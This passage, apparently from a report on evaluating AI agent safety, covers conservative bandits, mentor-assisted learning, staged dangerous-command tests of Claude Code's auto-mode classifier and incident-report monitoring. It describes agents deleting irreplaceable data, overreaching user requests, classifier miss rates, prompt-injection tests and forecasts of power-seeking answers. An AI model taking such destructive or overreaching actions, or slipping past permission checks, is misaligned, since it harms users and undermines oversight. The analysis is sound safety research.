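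The constraint protects only the reward that the company records. Suppose α is 10% and the company's logs, which omit severe failures, show a value of $1 a session for ask-first and $1.10 for act-first. At first, act-first's value could be as low as zero, so each act-first session uses $0.90 of the budget, which takes nine ask-first sessions to earn. After about 2,400 act-first sessions, the lower end of a 95% interval passes $0.90, and the constraint stops limiting act-first. The algorithm's own intervals are wider, so it would take longer. Those 2,400 sessions have a 95% chance of including no severe failure, and the logs would omit one if it occurred.

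With severe failures included, ask-first is worth $0.80 a session and act-first is worth $0.70, or 87.5% as much. The company would be breaking its own 90% limit while recording rewards 10% above the baseline.

Even complete records would not protect individual customers. A million ask-first sessions worth $0.80 each would build up a budget of $80,000, which would allow the algorithm four severe failures, each costing a different customer $20,000.

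### Facebook's video uploads

*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (Daulton, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a constrained bandit that Facebook tried on a service that handles millions of video uploads a day. The algorithm chooses among four resolutions for each video. Higher resolutions look better but take longer to upload, so more uploads fail.

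For each video, the algorithm draws a model of upload success from its current posterior distribution. It rules out any resolution whose predicted chance of success is less than (1 − α) times that of the existing system's choice. It then picks the remaining resolution with the highest expected reward. In A/B tests of different settings, every version that used plain Thompson sampling made uploads less reliable, while many constrained versions improved both quality and reliability.

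Daulton and colleagues applied the limit to each upload because a limit on the total could hide worse service for some users. In their simulations, an algorithm with only a limit on the total ended up breaking the per-upload limit more than 40% of the time when α was large.

This is good evidence that a constraint can work on a live product. But unlike the severe failures under act-first, failed uploads are common, the company learns of them quickly, and users can usually try again.

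### Trusted baselines in newer methods

Newer conservative methods still need a trusted baseline. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) apply the limit in every round instead of to the running total, and both assume the baseline's expected reward is known. Wu and colleagues showed that their own algorithm can estimate that value as it runs, with little loss in performance. But for act-first, the company would need to know how often ask-first causes severe failures, and one test records only about two of them.

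*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) extends the idea to cases where people compare two options instead of scoring each one, as they often do when companies train language models. An option's score is its probability of beating the best one available. The scores of the better option in each pair, added up over time, have to keep up with the baseline's. The method needs the baseline's scores, or at least bounds on them. When the budget runs low, the algorithm shows the baseline next to a less familiar option so it can keep learning. This is reasonable when the user only reads two answers, but an agent that carried out both actions could still do harm with the less familiar one.

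Cautious algorithms can also be slow to explore. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that an earlier method often uses the baseline for a very long time before trying anything else. A method's guarantee also may not hold in another setting. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) notes that users have to check the assumptions first because constraints and feedback differ.

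### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In a run of a million sessions, an algorithm whose regret grows like the square root of the number of sessions might lose the equivalent of 1,000 sessions' rewards, or 0.1% of the total. That is a good result if the loss is 1,000 wasted sessions, but a poor one if a single session can destroy a customer's only copy of its records.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Standard algorithms learn by trying every option, and under their guarantees the average regret can approach zero however large an early mistake was.

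*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent can learn which is which only by choosing, and it can't switch afterward. Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent that has chosen the bad action performs perfectly from then on, because no later action can change its rewards.

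A conservative bandit has the same weakness if its actions change the world. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm can reach a situation from which even the baseline policy has trouble recovering. If an agent has deleted a database, for example, switching the customer back to ask-first does not restore it.

### Learners that ask a mentor

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. The reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the rewards. Regret is

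(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout) − (agent's chance)

and the aim is for the total, not just the average per step, to approach zero. For act-first, the average reward would be 0.99998, which looks almost perfect. But its chance of completing a million sessions without a severe failure is 0.99998^1,000,000, or about two in a billion.

The paper first shows that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent may face far more kinds of situation than it has asked about, and it can only guess what to do in the others.

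The positive result assumes that the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. At each step, the agent

1. predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers;
2. finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action;
3. asks if that situation is too different, and otherwise takes the action.

The agent also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. As the number of steps grows, both its regret and the share of steps at which it asks approach zero.

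The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that also have to earn high rewards, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if one number is enough to describe a situation, but about 530,000 if describing it takes ten numbers.

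The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. The command to delete a test database may be almost the same as the command to delete a live one. If the two score as similar, permission to run the first could lead the agent to run the second without asking.

The guarantee is only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Users who approve nearly every prompt, as Claude Code's do, may not be careful enough mentors. For irreversible steps, the company could use a trained reviewer instead. If these steps are 0.8% of an agent's actions, as Anthropic estimated, the reviewer would see about 8,000 requests per million actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

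## Staged failures, forecasts and incident reports

A company can test whether people catch dangerous commands by planting one. This is much faster than waiting for an agent to propose one in live use, which may happen once in 100,000 sessions.

### Planted commands in Claude Code

Anthropic did this while deciding how often Claude Code should ask for permission. In manual mode, the agent waits for the user's approval before most edits and commands. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges risky. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions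 in recent versions.

For the main study behind this change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

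| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using them as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

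### Catch rates in the running example

The running example assumes that act-first doubles the number of severe failures. Suppose ask-first requests approval for every dangerous step, users catch a share c of them, and ten per million sessions still get through. Without approval requests, all of the dangerous steps get through:

act-first failures per million sessions = 10 / (1 − c)

| Share of dangerous steps that users catch | Act-first failures per million sessions | Cost of the extra failures per session | Net effect of act-first per session |
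|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 11.6 | $0.03 | +$0.07 |
| 33.3% | 15.0 | $0.10 | $0.00 |
| 50% | 20.0 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |
| 59.6% | 24.8 | $0.30 | −$0.20 |

Fewer approval requests don't necessarily mean more harm. Act-first does more harm than good only if users catch more than a third of the dangerous steps. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should drop the approval requests even without a replacement. A classifier that caught 89% would do better still, cutting severe failures from ten to about 1.3 per million sessions.

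Planting the commands also greatly reduced the data collection needed. At 11.6 dangerous steps per million sessions, a company would need about 91 million live sessions to see 1,053 of them.

### How much people catch elsewhere

The 59.6% in the table comes from another staged study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). It analyzed 113 people without a software background who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. When a model handled the routine actions and passed the rest to the user, including all seven overreaching ones, people blocked 53.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

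A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked the least, about 40%. They chose "ask" for most of their rules, and usually approved when the assistant asked.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands, made at most 18 decisions, and had good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real use. But they were working outside their own projects and had no data of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose customer records were at stake. They also knew they were being evaluated, though, which may have made them more careful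 than usual.

Claude Code users' 97% approval rate does not show how carefully they review requests, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do say no when a question seems worth reading.

### Flagged sessions and longer runs

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

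These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, there would be 630 flagged sessions with serious harm per million manual sessions and 720 per million auto mode sessions, reversing the comparison. The comparison reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they gave the agent.

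Self-selection also weakens the evidence on output. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests, but busy developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

Auto mode also lets the agent run longer without anyone watching, which could increase the number of dangerous commands it proposes. In the tester study, 86% of planted commands got past people and 11% got past the classifier. Auto mode therefore lets fewer dangerous commands through unless it leads the agent to propose at least 7.8 times as many. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose work across several code repositories used to stall on approvals and now runs uninterrupted, some of it unattended. An overnight job could easily take eight times as many steps as a supervised hour, but it also gets more done, so the fairer comparison is harm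 per finished task, which Anthropic has not published.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so for some users auto mode adds a check rather than replacing manual approval.

### Outside tests of auto mode

All of these results come from a company evaluating its own product, and no independent group seems to have repeated the tester study. The closest test since the launch is *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 682 tasks where a naive attempt at a reasonable-looking request would do damage. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, which supports the claim that auto mode is modestly safer than no check. The study used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, and it had no group with manual approval, so it cannot show whether auto mode is safer than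 asking the user.

An earlier test was much less favorable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which the classifier did not review. Of the actions it did review, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate on real traffic, and Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in workload.

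Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. On synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But the four miss rates, from 7% to 81%, mostly show how much a catch rate depends on which situations testers staged. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. The PocketOS case is closer to the ambiguous ones, because the agent treated its task as fixing a credential problem in a test environment. If the classifier missed 81% of dangerous commands and people still missed 86%, a 7% increase in the number of dangerous commands proposed would cancel auto mode's advantage.

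Anthropic also commissioned a test of whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack the agent. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted that such attacks would cause a disaster, would like more independent confirmation. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the limit is about 4%.

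### Forecasting from the highest observed probabilities

Planting a dangerous command shows what happens after an agent proposes one, but not how often agents propose them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting rare behavior across a large number of prompts, using a test too small to show that behavior.

An ordinary test sends each prompt once and records whether the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. Two prompts may both get a harmless answer on the first try, even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. They measure this probability either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular output or by sampling the same prompt hundreds of times.

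Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that for large n

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger n. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that one in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The factor is then three quarters:

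| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

The chance of at least one failure in a deployment then follows from combining all the prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a product look safer than it is.

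They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, but they covered only the model's choice of answers, not its actions.

### What a forecast could tell the act-first company

The company could build 1,000 realistic work situations, run act-first many times in each, using a copy of the data, and record how often it destroys something irreplaceable. This would take far more compute than sampling short answers, because each run is a whole session.

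The result would also be too rough to decide the launch. If a forecast of ten extra severe failures per million sessions is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true number could be anywhere from one to 100, at a cost of $0.02 to $2 a session. Act-first breaks even at $0.10, which falls within that range. Such a forecast could still give early warning of a much larger problem, such as 1,000 extra failures per million sessions.

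The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. A beta test can supply such prompts, but after launch users may bring new kinds of work and hand over riskier tasks as their trust grows. The ten highest scores may also miss the worst part of the tail. If act-first is dangerous only when it finds an access token with unusually broad permissions, and none of the 1,000 situations contains one, extending the line will not reveal the danger. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas popular models handle billions of prompts.

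### Sequential tests on incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Medicine has long collected them. In the United States, for example, patients, health workers and manufacturers report possible vaccine side effects to a national database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to monitor such reports as they arrive and detect when a group is suffering disproportionate harm.

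Dai and colleagues compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people exposed. If men aged 18 to 29 received 10% of vaccinations but filed half of the reports of a side effect, they are overrepresented by a factor of five. An analyst who ran an ordinary significance test after every report would eventually get a false alarm, so the method uses tests that stay valid no matter how often someone checks.

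One of these works like a series of bets. It starts with $1 and, after each report, multiplies the money by

- 1 + λ(1 − βμ) if the report comes from the group
- 1 − λβμ if it does not

where μ is the group's share of the population, β is the degree of overrepresentation being tested and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the group is overrepresented by less than β, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/α is at most α. Dai and colleagues monitored 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm, so the threshold was 29/0.1, or $290.

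With μ at 10%, β at 2 and λ at 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If half the reports come from the group, the money passes $290 after about 31 reports. The actual test usually takes longer because it starts with smaller bets and adjusts them as reports arrive.

Dai and colleagues replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination in 2021. Their tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between February 22 and April 20, depending on the test and the value of β. Published studies did not confirm until later that young men were the most affected group. But Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for, whereas in early 2021 someone would first have had to notice a few cases and suspect a pattern.

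### Reporting rates and missing denominators

A group can be overrepresented in the reports because it suffers more harm or because it reports harm more readily. If the group is overrepresented by a factor of β and reports its harms at most b times as readily as the average person, its risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if b is 1.25, a group overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 has at least 1.4 times the average risk. Estimating b requires information from outside the reports.

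Suppose half of all sessions use act-first and account for two thirds of the severe failures. With a 5% false alarm limit and the best bet from the start, the test would need about 53 reports to show that act-first causes more than its share. If users report every failure, that takes about 3.5 million sessions, not much less than the 4.7 million calculated earlier for the A/B test. If they report one failure in ten, it takes 35 million. Monitoring can reach that many sessions because it covers all users and continues beyond two weeks. But if act-first users are half as likely to report a failure, both groups file the same number of reports, and the test will never detect the difference.

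The company at least knows how many sessions each version has had, which outsiders usually do not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 158 describe confirmed harm. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex for 61. These reports come without session counts, so they cannot show which agent is safer. If people used Claude Code twice as much as Codex, its rate of reports would be lower.

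A change in defaults makes raw counts even harder to interpret. If auto mode went from 20% to 80% of sessions and total use stayed the same, reports of auto mode failures would quadruple even if the failure rate stayed constant. News coverage adds to the problem by drawing wide attention to some cases. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, published six weeks after the change in defaults, relayed a developer's since-deleted post about Claude Code destroying a live project. The story is a good reason to investigate that kind of failure, but it can't show whether such failures have become more common.

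Public reports are still a good source of failures that few people would have thought to stage. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the system treats that symbol as shorthand for the directory. Now that this failure is known, any company can stage it.

### Combining the methods

| | Chance that a dangerous step gets through | Total frequency of harm | Failures nobody thought to stage |
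|---|---|---|---|
| Staged failures | Yes, for the kinds of step staged | No | No |
| Forecasts | Only if the test includes the approval check | Roughly, if test prompts resemble real use | Only if the prompts can trigger them and the company can recognize them |
| Incident reports | No | Only with the number of sessions and the reporting rate | Yes, if someone notices and reports them |

A company can combine staged tests with the precursor counts described earlier. In the example of unauthorized deletions, ask-first's rate was

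1,000 × 50% × 2% = 10 severe failures per million sessions

The company can count the 1,000 deletions that the assistant starts from its logs, and it can use a staged test to estimate the 50% that go ahead despite the approval step. The 2% that destroy something irreplaceable is harder to estimate. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 40% of the reports with a known outcome described losses that the user could not fully recover, but people are much more likely to write about a lost project than about a folder they restored in a minute. Using 40% in place of 2% would therefore inflate ask-first's rate to 200 per million. The company would get a better estimate by following up a random sample of completed deletions. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 irreplaceable losses, enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point.
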